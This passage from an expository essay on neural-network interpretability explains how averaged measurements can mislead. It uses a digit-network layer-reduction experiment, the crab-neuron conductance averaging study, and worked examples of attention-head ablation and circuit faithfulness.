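Another experiment shows how much the choice of interventions matters. Asiaee reduced a layer of a small digit-recognition network from 512 units to 256 using several methods. He then swapped some of the remaining units' values between two images, in both the original and the reduced network, and checked whether the two networks still gave the same answer.

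| How the layer was reduced | Agreement, each unit swapped with probability 0.1 | Agreement, probability 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Removed the least variable units | 99.0% | 68.9% |
| Replaced removed units with a function of the others | 98.4% | 55.9% |
| Removed random units | 95.4% | 52.1% |

A narrow interval around either column does not show which column is relevant. Asiaee likewise says that the method measures a chosen quantity reliably but cannot show whether that quantity captures the mechanism.

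### When the average describes no member of the group

Almost all of these scores are averages over prompts. Averages can also mislead in physiology, as Golowasch, Goldman and colleagues showed in *Failure of Averaging in the Construction of a Conductance-Based Neuron Model* (2002). They started from measurements of the same identified neuron in 22 crab preparations, in which each of three potassium conductances varied three- or fourfold. To study the effects of such variation, they simulated 2,000 neurons with random strengths for five conductances. In 164 of these neurons, each burst had exactly one spike, but a neuron built from their average conductances fired three spikes per burst.

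The reason is that a second spike requires both a large sodium conductance, to produce it, and a large potassium conductance, to reset the membrane after the first, so a neuron fires only one spike if either is small. One of the 164 had a sodium conductance of 400 and a potassium conductance of 20, and another had a sodium conductance of 50 and a potassium conductance of 100. Averaging the two gives a sodium conductance of 225 and a potassium conductance of 60, neither of which is small. On a plot of the two conductances, the one-spike neurons form an L, and the average lies between its arms.

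Taking the spread of the values into account did not solve the problem with the average. Golowasch and colleagues drew 500 more neurons from within one standard deviation of the average, allowing for correlations, and only 28 per cent fired single spikes. Averaging did work for neurons with two or more spikes per burst. It also worked well enough in 1952, when Hodgkin and Huxley fitted their rate formulas to measurements pooled from several axons.

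The remedy is to measure several conductances in the same cell, but this is often difficult with a voltage clamp. Saska and Nowotny (2016), in *Methods for building accurate models of individual neurons*, point out that many drugs don't wash out fully, so experimenters measure different conductances in different cells and then combine them. A model built from these combined measurements can fail even if every measurement is accurate.

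Averages can be similarly misleading for circuits. Suppose a network uses head P on half of the prompts and head Q on the other half, and ablating the head in use lowers the output logit by 2. Each head's average effect is then 1. A researcher who saw only the averages might conclude that both heads contribute on every prompt, and would predict that ablating P lowers the logit by 1 each time. Ablating P actually lowers it by 2 on the prompts that use P and by 0 on the rest.

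An average can also make a circuit look faithful when it isn't. If the network's logit difference is 3 on all prompts, and the circuit's is 5 on half of them and 1 on the rest, the two averages match, but the circuit is wrong by 2 on each one. Averaging the size of the error on each prompt would reveal this.

The comparison is inexact because the crab neurons were different cells, while a circuit study usually runs one network on different inputs. But the same remedy applies, and it is much easier to use in a network, where a researcher can measure every head on the same prompt, plot the effects against one another, and look for separate groups of prompts before averaging.
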